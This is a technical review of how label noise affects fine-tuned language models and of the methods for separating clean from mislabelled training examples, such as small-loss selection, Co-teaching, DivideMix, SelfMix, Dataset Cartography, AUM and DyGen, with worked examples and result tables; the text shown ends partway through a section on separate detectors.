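# Separating Clean from Mislabelled Training Data Before Fine-Tuning Language Models

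## Label noise and how fine-tuned language models learn it

Fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as sending customer messages to the right department. Usually each example pairs a text with a label, and usually some of the labels are wrong, which researchers call label noise. They distinguish the observed label, which an example has in the dataset, from the true label, which it should have. A model that trains for long enough learns to reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones, and its answers on new text get worse. Some methods try to prevent this by dividing the dataset into examples that are probably correct and examples that are probably mislabelled, then treating the two parts differently in training. Judging these methods requires some understanding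 of how and when wrong labels affect a model.

### From a sentence to a loss

A model classifying the review "The soup was cold and nobody apologised" as positive or negative computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 3 for negative and 0 for positive give probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The loss is 0.05 if the dataset has "negative" and 3.05 if an annotator wrote "positive" by mistake. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the average loss, and here the wrong label pushes on the logits about twenty times as hard as the right one would.

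*DyGen* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of label noise as a gap between two average losses. The practitioner wants a low loss against the true labels, but can only compute the loss against the observed ones.

This literature covers two kinds of language model. An encoder model, such as BERT, reads a whole text at once. For classification, practitioners add a small layer on top that produces one logit per class. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Practitioners write each example as text, with the input (such as a review) followed by its label, and compute the loss only on the label. The logits then cover the model's whole vocabulary, so the model can also fail by producing a word that isn't a label.

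Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, whose product is added to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at low precision.

### Kinds of wrong label

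The noise rate is the share of examples whose observed label is wrong. Published rates can be hard to compare, because experimenters often corrupt clean data deliberately and count the result in different ways. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, point out that a new label drawn at random from all the classes sometimes matches the true one. Redrawing 40% of the labels in a clean dataset this way makes 36% of all labels wrong when there are ten classes, and only 20% when there are two.

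Errors also differ in their pattern. Suppose a company sorts messages into billing, refunds, shipping and technical support.

- Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. "Please send me my March invoice" belongs to billing, and a wrong label for it is equally likely to be refunds, shipping or technical support.
- Asymmetric noise turns one class into one particular other class. "You charged me twice for one order" belongs to billing, and whenever a billing message gets a wrong label, that label is refunds.
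- Instance-dependent noise has an error probability that depends on the text itself. Annotators often put "Your app crashed while I was paying and now I see two charges" under technical support, and hardly ever make a mistake with the invoice request.

A noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each observed label for each true class, can fully describe symmetric or asymmetric noise. Instance-dependent noise would need a different matrix for every text. Zhuang and colleagues say that assuming a single matrix is often unrealistic for real errors.

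The noise pattern determines how much more common the correct label is than each wrong label. With 40% symmetric noise over ten classes, 60% of the examples in a class keep the correct label and each wrong label gets about 4%. With two classes, the same noise rate leaves 60% with the correct label and 40% with the single wrong one. Asymmetric noise produces that narrower gap however many classes there are.

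Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared symmetric noise with confusable wrong labels on an encoder model that reads a message and picks one of several named options. Trained on 2,818 examples with their original labels, the model reached 86.9% accuracy. Symmetric noise made no detectable difference at 10%, but it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points at 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%. Replacing 20% of the labels with the option that models trained without added noise most often confused with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than double the drop from symmetric noise at the same rate. Each figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which if anything exaggerates the gap.

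### Where wrong labels come from

Some label errors come from human annotators. Experts make few errors, while paid crowd workers, who are cheaper, make many more. *REALM* (2026) describes each annotator by the probability that their label is right, whereas ordinary fine-tuning treats everyone's labels as equally reliable. Other errors come from automatic labelling, in which a program matches texts against a database or applies hand-written rules. Increasingly, a large language model writes the labels and a smaller model learns from them.

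*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared these sources on the same 5,885 news sentences, using named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations. The noise level, measured against a carefully corrected version, was 5.5% for the experts' labels, 31.3% for matching against knowledge bases, 36.6% for the crowd workers' majority vote and 40.4% for a vote among rules and older models. GPT-3.5's labels were the noisiest, at 45.6%, largely because it marked ordinary nouns as names.

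That last figure is out of date. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, had a newer model, gpt-oss-120b, label the same benchmark and got noise levels of 15% to 25%, depending on the prompt. On three other datasets, labelled by gpt-oss-120b and a second model, noise ranged from about 20% to 39%. The smaller models fine-tuned on these labels learned the errors. On OntoNotes, which has 18 entity types, a small model fine-tuned on the machine-written labels scored 65.5 out of 100, nearly the same as the large model's 66.2. With clean labels, the small model scored 82.0.

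Labels are much more accurate on simpler tasks. In Khan and Misri's data, a language model wrote the messages and their labels, and a second pass dropped every message for which it could not recover the intended answer. A model from another family then disagreed with only 3.5% of the labels in the test items.

### The memorisation effect

Neural networks tend to fit correct labels early in training and wrong ones later. Many methods for finding wrong labels depend on this memorisation effect. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by giving random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in two standard datasets. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks still failed to fit many of the training labels, then fell as the networks fitted the random ones.

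The usual explanation is that correct labels agree with one another. A single wrong label may push the weights harder than a single right one, as with the soup review, but thousands of correct labels push them towards the same rule, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel out. Once the model has fitted the correct examples, their losses shrink to almost nothing and the remaining errors dominate the updates. Zhuang and colleagues give a version of this explanation that requires the errors not to share a systematic bias strong enough to outweigh the clean data.

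Baygorrea and Gomes have since measured this process by epoch, or pass through the training data. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with 40% symmetric noise. After five epochs, it predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images, although it had never seen those true labels. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% at about the same time. The network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epoch 20 and nearly all of them by epoch 200, when test accuracy was down to 65.9%.

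For language models the classic account is that of Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on named entity recognition after shuffling up to half of the training labels, and they saw three phases:

1. Fitting. BERT picks up the general patterns, and its scores on the training data and on held-out data rise together.
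2. Settling. Both scores stay almost flat for several epochs. BERT goes on giving the true labels to the mislabelled words and ignores the wrong ones. The more noise there is, the shorter this phase.
3. Memorisation. BERT starts to fit the wrong labels. Its training score climbs and its held-out score drops.

The long settling phase was unexpected. With 30% noise, BERT's held-out score during this phase was only 0.9% below its score on clean data, and exactly when training stopped hardly mattered. Tänzer and colleagues attribute this plateau to pre-training, BERT's earlier learning from general text. The same network trained from random weights had no such plateau, and neither did a pre-trained image network. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other encoder models, also showed the three phases.

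Zhuang and colleagues observed the same drift in an encoder's representations. The encoder maps each text to a point in space, and texts of the same class form a cluster. Early in fine-tuning, mislabelled texts were near the cluster of their true class, but over the following epochs they moved to the cluster of their observed label.

At least small autoregressive models can behave the same way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong sums. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct sum for practically all of the corrupted additions. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong sums it was trained on. Even then, its middle layers often still held the correct sum, but the final layer overrode it.

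Models do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on arithmetic, using the whole dataset for each weight update. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly ahead of correct ones, as did a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They attribute this to each wrong label having a stronger effect on the weights. The finding may not carry over to language-model fine-tuning, which normally uses small batches. Real annotation errors are a bigger worry. In the NoiseBench experiments, a fine-tuned encoder fitted the mistakes of actual annotators from the start.

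### What flipped labels do to GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) examines how much wrong labels harm autoregressive models after an ordinary, short fine-tuning run. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in full and used QLoRA for Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). None of these models is recent. One task was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with 10,000 training examples and 1,000 clean test examples. In one set of runs, the researchers flipped labels. In another, they kept the labels but added typing errors to about a tenth of the words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

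| Model | Clean data | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 | 90.91 |
| Qwen2 | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 | 94.21 |
| Llama-2 | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 |

Typing and grammatical errors had almost no effect. Flipped labels cut Qwen2's accuracy from 94.41% to 57.72%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-2's accuracy held up until 30% noise, then fell about 13 points in one step.

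The Llama-2 row is hard to interpret because the model did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with 20% or with none. The researchers trained it again at 40% with three other random seeds, which set the order of the data and the random part of the starting weights. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so the same dataset can leave the model unharmed or ruin it, depending on the seed. Most of the other figures come from one seed each, so differences of a few points between neighbouring cells mean little.

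The GPT-2 figure at 40% noise comes from a run in which the researchers chose which review labels to flip by their estimated influence on the model. When they flipped labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. Flips chosen by influence depend on the text, so they are instance-dependent noise, and in this one comparison they did clearly more harm than random errors at the same rate. LoRA did not protect GPT-2, which scored 73.92% with it and 75.51% without it.

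The other two tasks were answering questions about a passage and translating from English to French. For both, the researchers replaced the correct output with an unrelated one from elsewhere in the data. At 40% noise, Qwen2's question-answering score fell from 68.00 to 49.72, while its translation score fell only from 44.80 to 42.68. Llama-2 was also erratic on question answering, scoring 79.00 at 20% noise, 52.2 at 30% and 73.93 at 40%.

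### How to score a split

A separation method splits a dataset into a clean subset, which it classifies as correctly labelled, and a flagged subset, which it classifies as mislabelled. When the true labels are known, as when experimenters add the errors themselves, two numbers measure the quality of the split. Selection precision is the share of the clean subset that is correctly labelled. Selection recall is the share of all correctly labelled examples that are in the clean subset.

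A detector's precision should be judged against random selection, whose precision depends on the noise rate. If 40% of 10,000 examples are mislabelled, 6,000 are clean. Picking 5,000 at random gives about 3,000 clean ones, so precision is about 60% and recall about 50%. In general, random selection has an expected precision of one minus the noise rate, however many examples are picked, and an expected recall equal to the share of the dataset picked. A precision of 92% is therefore much better than random at 40% noise, slightly better at 10%, and worse at 5%.

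Tänzer and colleagues built a simple, successful detector of mislabelled words. After four epochs, they used a loss threshold to split the training words into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and flagged the high-loss words as mislabelled. At a noise rate of 10%, 92.18% of the flagged words were mislabelled, and the detector caught 95.90% of all mislabelled words. Treated as a way to select clean words, it has a selection precision of about 99.5%, against a random baseline of 90%, and a recall of about 99%. At a noise rate of 40%, the precision is about 98% against a baseline of 60%. These conditions are very favourable, because the errors are random and the model ignores random errors for several epochs.

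Researchers disagree about how to separate clean from mislabelled examples, and whether to separate them at all. Some rely on the model being trained. Small-loss selection, for instance, treats the examples with the lowest current loss as clean. Others prefer a separate detector, because a model that selects its own training data can keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Others use a stronger language model to flag labels that look wrong. Still others would keep every example and change how the model learns from the doubtful ones.

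## The view that a model's own training reveals wrong labels

A fine-tuning run already produces most of the evidence needed to find wrong labels. At every epoch the model assigns a probability to each observed label, and because of the memorisation effect that probability usually rises early for a correct label and late for a wrong one. Researchers call the saved record of these probabilities across epochs the training dynamics.

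The approach needs no clean examples, no second annotator and no other model, and keeping the log adds little compute to the training run. It also uses information that an outside judge may lack. Whether "You charged me twice for one order" belongs to billing or refunds depends on how a particular company divides up its work, which the message alone doesn't show. The model in training learns this from the company's other labels, so a label that it is slow to fit probably breaks the company's own pattern. Pre-trained language models should suit the approach especially well, because Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT did not fit random errors for several epochs, which leaves plenty of time to take the measurement.

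According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), treating low-loss examples as clean is a dominant empirical remedy for label noise, though such methods often lack theoretical guarantees. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) describes the pattern behind this strategy as well established.

### Two labels over three epochs

Suppose a model is learning to classify reviews as positive or negative. Over three epochs, it gives one review's correct label probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and another review's wrong label probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The table also shows the cross-entropy loss for each.

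| Epoch | Correct label: probability | Correct label: loss | Wrong label: probability | Wrong label: loss | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

A rule that flags every loss above 1 catches the wrong label after the first or second epoch but misses it after the third, when the model has memorised it. The gap between the two labels' losses shrinks from 1.8 to 0.4 because the wrong label's loss has much further to fall. The wrong label also finishes with exactly the loss that the correct one started with, so a loss of 0.51 cannot be interpreted without knowing the epoch and the losses of the other examples.

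### Small-loss selection and the Gaussian mixture

Small-loss selection applies this view directly. The model first trains on the whole dataset for a short warm-up. The practitioner then ranks the examples by loss, keeps those with the lowest losses as the clean subset, and continues training on them, usually repeating the selection periodically. Deciding how many examples to keep is difficult because the noise rate of a real dataset is rarely known. If it were known to be 40%, the natural choice would be to keep 60% of the examples.

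A Gaussian mixture avoids this by estimating the split from the losses. It treats the losses as coming from two overlapping bell curves, one with a low average for the correct labels and one with a higher average for the wrong ones. A procedure called expectation–maximisation starts with a guess at the two curves and calculates how likely each loss is to have come from each curve. It then re-estimates the curves using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each example's clean probability is the resulting probability that its loss belongs to the curve with the lower average.

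Suppose the low curve has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 and covers 60% of the examples, while the high curve has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An example with a loss of 0.5 then has about a 92% probability of being clean, and one with a loss of 0.8 has about a 17% probability. Practitioners commonly set the cutoff at 50%, which here falls between those two losses.

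The mixture returns two groups whether or not the dataset contains two kinds of label, and it only works if the model hasn't yet memorised the errors. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) ran into the memorisation problem in *DivideMix*, on images with 40% asymmetric label noise. Their network fitted the wrong labels during the warm-up, so most losses dropped to nearly zero and the mixture could no longer separate the two groups. They fixed this by adding a penalty for overconfident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again.

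### Co-teaching

To keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks side by side and had each choose examples for the other. For every small batch of training data:

1. Both networks compute a loss for each example.
2. Each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

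Both networks start by training on nearly all the data, because they hardly learn the wrong labels early on, and then drop more examples as the risk of memorising those labels grows. The share they keep falls linearly over the first ten epochs, from 100% to one minus the noise rate. With 45% noise, they keep 95.5% of each batch in the first epoch and 55% from the tenth epoch onwards.

Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they mislabelled 45% of the training images, always replacing a given class with the same wrong one. Ordinary training reached 49.5% accuracy and Co-teaching 72.6%. With half of the labels wrong at random, the figures were 48.9% and 74.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Co-teaching reached 41.4% against 25.2% for ordinary training when half of the labels were wrong at random, but only 34.8% against 32.0%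 when 45% were wrong in the class-to-class way.

These runs assumed a known noise rate, and the method is sensitive to it. On handwritten digits with 45% asymmetric noise, Co-teaching scored 87.6% when the final share of dropped examples equalled the noise rate. It scored 66.7% when that share was half the noise rate, 97.9% when it was 1.25 times the noise rate, and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times. Han and colleagues suggest estimating an unknown noise rate from validation data, which weakens the claim that the method needs only the training log.

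### DivideMix

Co-teaching makes no use of the examples it drops. Li and colleagues wanted to keep using the inputs from such examples, since a photograph of a dog is still useful to a model even if someone labelled it a cat. Their method, DivideMix, therefore treats the flagged examples as unlabelled and uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together.

After the warm-up, each network fits a Gaussian mixture to its own losses and passes the resulting split to the other network. The networks then handle the two parts differently:

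- For an example in the clean subset, the network blends the observed label with its own prediction, using the clean probability as the weight. If the label is "cat", the clean probability is 0.8 and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the new target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.
- For a flagged example, both networks throw the label away, and the average of their predictions takes its place.

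Training also uses MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their targets in the same proportions, to keep the network from memorising individual images.

On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels redrawn at random, ordinary training ended at 57.9% test accuracy and DivideMix at 94.4%. With 40% asymmetric noise, the figures were 72.3% and 92.1%. It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the split itself, because DivideMix also benefits from blending labels, using altered copies of each image, and averaging two networks at test time. Replacing the blended labels in the clean subset with the original ones lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points under asymmetric noise.

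### SelfMix and the move to text

The evidence so far comes from images, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that both small-loss selection and its semi-supervised successor succeeded there. Qiao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *SelfMix*, adapted the combination to text classification with BERT. They kept the Gaussian mixture and the 50% cut-off, and again replaced the flagged labels with the model's own predictions, sharpened to make them more confident, but they had to change three other things.

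SelfMix averages the vectors that BERT produces for two whole texts, because words can't be averaged directly the way pixels can. For example, weighting a billing message's vector at 0.7 and a shipping message's at 0.3 makes a training example with the target 70% billing, 30% shipping.

Instance-dependent noise can also give classes very different typical losses, so that a suspicious example in an easy class has a lower loss than an ordinary one in a hard class. For this kind of noise, Qiao and colleagues subtract the average loss of the example's observed class from the example's loss and divide by that class's standard deviation before fitting the mixture.

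SelfMix trains one model, while DivideMix trains two. It relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, so each step in effect trains a slightly different model. An extra loss term trains the model to give the same answer on two passes over the same text with different parts switched off. SelfMix turns dropout off when selecting examples.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent at 40% noise, averaged over five runs. In each cell, the first figure comes from the best of six epochs and the second from the last.

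| Dataset and noise | Plain BERT | Co-teaching | SelfMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions, asymmetric | 89.0 / 69.9 | 92.8 / 90.1 | 94.1 / 93.8 |
| AG News, asymmetric | 91.6 / 74.0 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 92.8 / 92.4 |
| IMDB reviews, asymmetric | 87.7 / 61.8 | 88.5 / 84.4 | 90.2 / 90.1 |
| AG News, instance-dependent | 72.7 / 69.0 | 73.1 / 70.6 | 84.0 / 83.7 |
| IMDB reviews, instance-dependent | 76.6 / 60.6 | 76.1 / 69.1 | 82.8 / 78.9 |

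SelfMix beats plain BERT by up to 28 points on the last epoch, when BERT has memorised the errors, but by 1 to 5 points on the best epoch under asymmetric noise. Qiao and colleagues chose the best epoch by test accuracy, which a practitioner without clean data can't measure, so the benefit in practice lies somewhere between the two. Under instance-dependent noise, SelfMix is clearly better at both epochs. Qiao and colleagues created that noise by flipping the labels of texts that another classifier found closest to the boundary between classes.

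Symmetric noise had little effect on BERT. With 40% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.1% on TREC and from 94.0% to 92.5% on AG News, so the main comparison excludes symmetric noise. The split is not the only source of the gains. Under 40% asymmetric noise on IMDB, removing the term that makes the two passes agree cut last-epoch accuracy from 90.1% to 76.0%.

### Dataset Cartography

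The methods above judge an example by its current loss. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead looked back over the whole run and computed three scores for each example:

- Confidence is the average, over all epochs, of the probability that the model gives to the observed label.
- Variability is the standard deviation of that probability across epochs.
- Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model's top prediction matches the observed label.

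In the worked example, the correct label has a confidence of (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.77, a variability of 0.12 and a correctness of 3 out of 3. The wrong label has a confidence of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.30, a variability of 0.22 and a correctness of 1 out of 3. A practitioner who looks only at the last epoch sees that the model predicts both labels. The average still separates them because it includes the earlier epochs, when the model gave the wrong label a low probability.

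Swayamdipta and colleagues call a plot of confidence against variability a data map. They built maps for four English datasets with RoBERTa-large and found three regions in each. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability because the model's predictions keep changing during training. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and the researchers expected to find the wrong labels among them.

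They tested the expectation by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 commonsense puzzles, and retraining. The flipped examples moved to low confidence, and some also became more variable. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, but the test was easy because they had flipped only labels from the easy-to-learn region. A classifier that used only variability had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 70%.

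The check on naturally occurring errors is more informative. Applied to the original data, the classifier flagged only 31 WinoGrande puzzles, but about 15,000 of the 500,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabelled random samples of flagged and unflagged examples from both datasets without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to decide, against 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. The score therefore finds problems far more often than chance would, but a quarter to a third of the flags were wrong, even counting ambiguous examples as hits.

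The user chooses the borders between the regions. In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) applied the method to three Russian text datasets and set the borders at the median, which makes about half of any dataset ambiguous by definition. To filter the data, they instead sorted the examples by confidence and cut where the curve bent most sharply, which removed 9% to 14% of each dataset. The filtering never improved on training with all the data, although it did less damage than removing the same number of examples at random.

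Shevchenko and Bruches trained for ten epochs to collect stable statistics, whereas ordinary fine-tuning took three. Recording more epochs can reduce some of the method's advantage. If the model in the worked example trained for seven more epochs and gave both labels a probability of 0.95 each time, the gap in confidence would shrink from 0.47 to 0.14. They name this as the main drawback of scoring examples with a model that trains on them. However, the method needs only one training run, while the cross-validation method they compared it with needs several.

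### Area Under the Margin

Probabilities squeeze large differences together near 0 and 1, and Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, work with logits, the raw scores, instead. The margin at one epoch is the logit of the observed label minus the largest logit among all the other labels:

M = z(observed label) − max z(any other label)

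A positive margin means that the model predicts the observed label. A negative one means that it prefers something else. The Area Under the Margin, or AUM, is the average margin over T epochs:

AUM = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_T) / T

With two classes, the margin equals the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the observed label. In the worked example, the correct label has margins of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.20, which average to an AUM of 1.33. The wrong label has margins of −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41, which average to −1.06. Averaging matters because margins fluctuate between epochs. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabelled image. The single-epoch margins crossed several times, but the running averages separated after a few epochs and stayed apart.

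It would be convenient to flag every example with a negative AUM, but on a noisy version of CIFAR-100 up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had one. Pleiss and colleagues find a threshold by planting examples that they know to be wrong. For a dataset with N examples and c classes, the procedure goes like this:

1. Pick N / (c + 1) examples at random and give them the label of a new class that doesn't exist. With 10,000 customer messages and four departments, 2,000 messages go to an imaginary fifth department.
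2. Train the model on everything, recording margins, and stop at the point where one would normally first lower the learning rate (the size of the weight updates).
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the planted examples fall below.
4. Flag every real example at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different set of planted examples, because the first run can't judge the ones that it relabelled.

The examples in the imaginary class have nothing in common, so the model can only learn the class by memorising them, and their margins resemble those of other mislabelled examples. Random labels from the existing classes would work less well, because they might happen to correct examples that were already mislabelled. The two shortened runs together take about as much compute as one full training run.

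On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, removing the flagged images and retraining cut the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% when training on only the correctly labelled images. The method also helped with real labelling errors. When Pleiss and colleagues removed 17.8% of a collection of about 100,000 images labelled by web search, the error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%.

The method works poorly when the rate of asymmetric noise is high. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset are labelled "dog". A model whose probabilities match these frequencies prefers "bird" for every bird, but only by 60 to 40, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of about −0.4. A bird planted in the imaginary eleventh class has a margin of about −1.8, because only one example in eleven has that label. The planted examples set the threshold, so it falls far below the margins of the actual errors, and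 most of them pass. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, the method cut the error from 23.7% to 10.3% at 20% asymmetric noise. At 40%, it cut the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while the best competing method, which changes the loss function, reached 16.0%. The same would happen if a company labelled two in five of its billing messages as refunds.

Pleiss and colleagues used only images. *LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) applies the margin to text and rescales it according to how similar the competing labels are.

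### DyGen: following texts through embedding space

Zhuang and colleagues object that loss, confidence and margin all come from the output of a classifier that is learning the wrong labels. Their method, DyGen, instead uses each text's position in the encoder's representation space, one step before the classifier's output. Mislabelled texts drift from one cluster to another, and DyGen turns this drift into a score.

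At each epoch, DyGen computes the centre of every class as the average position of the texts with that observed label, then measures each text's distance to the centre of its own observed class. A mislabelled text starts far from that centre and moves closer, so its distances have a high mean and a high standard deviation across epochs. DyGen adds the two to score each text. The user supplies an estimated noise rate, and DyGen flags that share of the texts, taking the highest scores first. It then gives each flagged text the most common label among its nearest unflagged neighbours.

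These labels are only a first guess, so DyGen then trains a second model, a variational autoencoder, which treats the true label as a hidden quantity and infers it from the text's path through the space and the noisy classifier's predicted label. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 70% chance of refunds and a 30% chance of billing. If the second model estimates that, for messages with this kind of path, the true label is billing 50% of the time when the classifier predicts refunds and 95% of the time when it predicts billing, the corrected probability of billing is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 64%. The label therefore changes from refunds to billing. DyGen trains several copies of both models together, penalises disagreement between them, and averages their answers.

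Zhuang and colleagues report that their method beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 3.10 percentage points of accuracy on two datasets with synthetic noise, and by 1.48 points on three datasets with real noise from hand-written labelling rules. The synthetic figure averages twelve settings, and three of them, all at 40% noise, account for more than 60% of the total gain. At 20% noise on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, the gain was between 0.5 and 0.7 points. The earlier method used for the 1.48-point figure wasn't the best one on every real-noise dataset. Compared with the best earlier method on each, the average gain is 1.2 points.

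On real noise, DyGen improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points on ChemProt (relations between chemicals and proteins), 5.1 on TREC and 1.7 on SemEval. These gains are useful and larger than Co-teaching's results on the same data, which ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.1. But DyGen relied on more than the training log: it used an estimated noise rate, and Zhuang and colleagues used a clean development set to choose which version of each model to report, for DyGen and its competitors alike.

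### Confirmation bias

The main objection is that the selection depends on the model being trained. If a mislabelled example has a low loss, it enters the clean subset. The model trains on it, its loss falls further, and it looks even cleaner at the next selection. A correctly labelled example that the model finds difficult gets flagged as mislabelled, receives no further training on its label, and so keeps its high loss. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) describes this feedback, known as confirmation bias, as a circle in which selection affects training and the training loss in turn influences selection.

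Co-teaching and DivideMix add a second network. Two networks that start from different random weights and see the data in a different order make partly different mistakes, so one may filter out an error that the other lets through. Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a version of MentorNet that selects small-loss examples with a single network. With 45% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the single network reached 58.1% accuracy and the pair reached 72.6%. With 50% symmetric noise, the difference was only 3 points.

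Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing one network from DivideMix and changing nothing else. Under 40% asymmetric noise, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.6%. Using only one of two jointly trained networks at test time gave 91.4%, so about half of that loss did not come from selection. On CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels redrawn at random, the corresponding figures were 31.0%, 29.2% and 27.2%. The second network therefore reduces confirmation bias, but in DivideMix the effect was modest.

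The benefit of a second network may be smaller still for language models. Two copies of BERT start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in the new classification layer, the order of the data and the random effects of dropout, so they are less likely to disagree. A second network also doesn't help with an error that both would learn. If most of the double-charge messages in the dataset are wrongly labelled "refunds", both networks will learn that rule and treat those messages as clean.

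Early stopping is another way to keep a model from training on its own choices. In the AUM procedure, the selecting model stops before it has memorised much, and a fresh model then trains on the cleaned data. This allows only one attempt at selection, whereas the repeated selection in DivideMix separates clean and wrong labels better as training goes on. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop. Tänzer and colleagues found with BERT that the exact moment hardly matters for random errors, and some recent methods use fluctuations in the model's predictions as a signal. But early stopping relies on a period in which the model has learned the task and not yet the mistakes, and no such period occurred with the human errors in NoiseBench.

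## The view that the detector should be separate from the final model

Co-teaching weakens confirmation bias by adding a second network. A more thorough remedy, which *Weed Out, Then Harvest* recommends, is to split the dataset with something other than the final model and then train the final model on the result.

A separate detector also produces the split before the final training run, so a person can read the flagged examples before deleting any. The final model can be of any kind and can train with the ordinary loss. But the detector takes extra compute, and a mistake in its split is permanent, whereas DivideMix revises its split at every epoch. A detector that learned from the same wrong labels may also accept them for the same reasons the final model would, so it may be less independent than it looks.

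### Brodley and Friedl's filters

The idea is older than deep learning. To test a suspected outlier, statisticians can fit a model without it and see how badly the model predicts it. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, applied the same test to labels:

1. Divide the training data into four parts.
2. Train three different classifiers on three of the parts. They used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar example) and a linear classifier.
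3. Have each classifier predict the labels of the fourth part. A prediction that differs from the observed label is a vote against that label.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, remove examples according to the votes, and train the final classifier on the rest.

They compared three filters. A single filter relies on one classifier, a majority filter removes an example when at least two of the three classifiers vote against it, and a consensus filter removes it only when all three do.

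Brodley and Friedl asked experts which classes people tend to confuse in each of five datasets, then swapped labels between those classes, such as grassland and wooded grassland in a set of satellite measurements. The table shows one setting from that dataset, in which 14.2% of all labels were wrong. Precision and recall are calculated from Brodley and Friedl's counts of discarded examples, and the last column is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining examples.

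| Filter | Selection precision | Selection recall | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Consensus | 93% | 93% | 82.8% |
| Majority | 96% | 80% | 85.0% |

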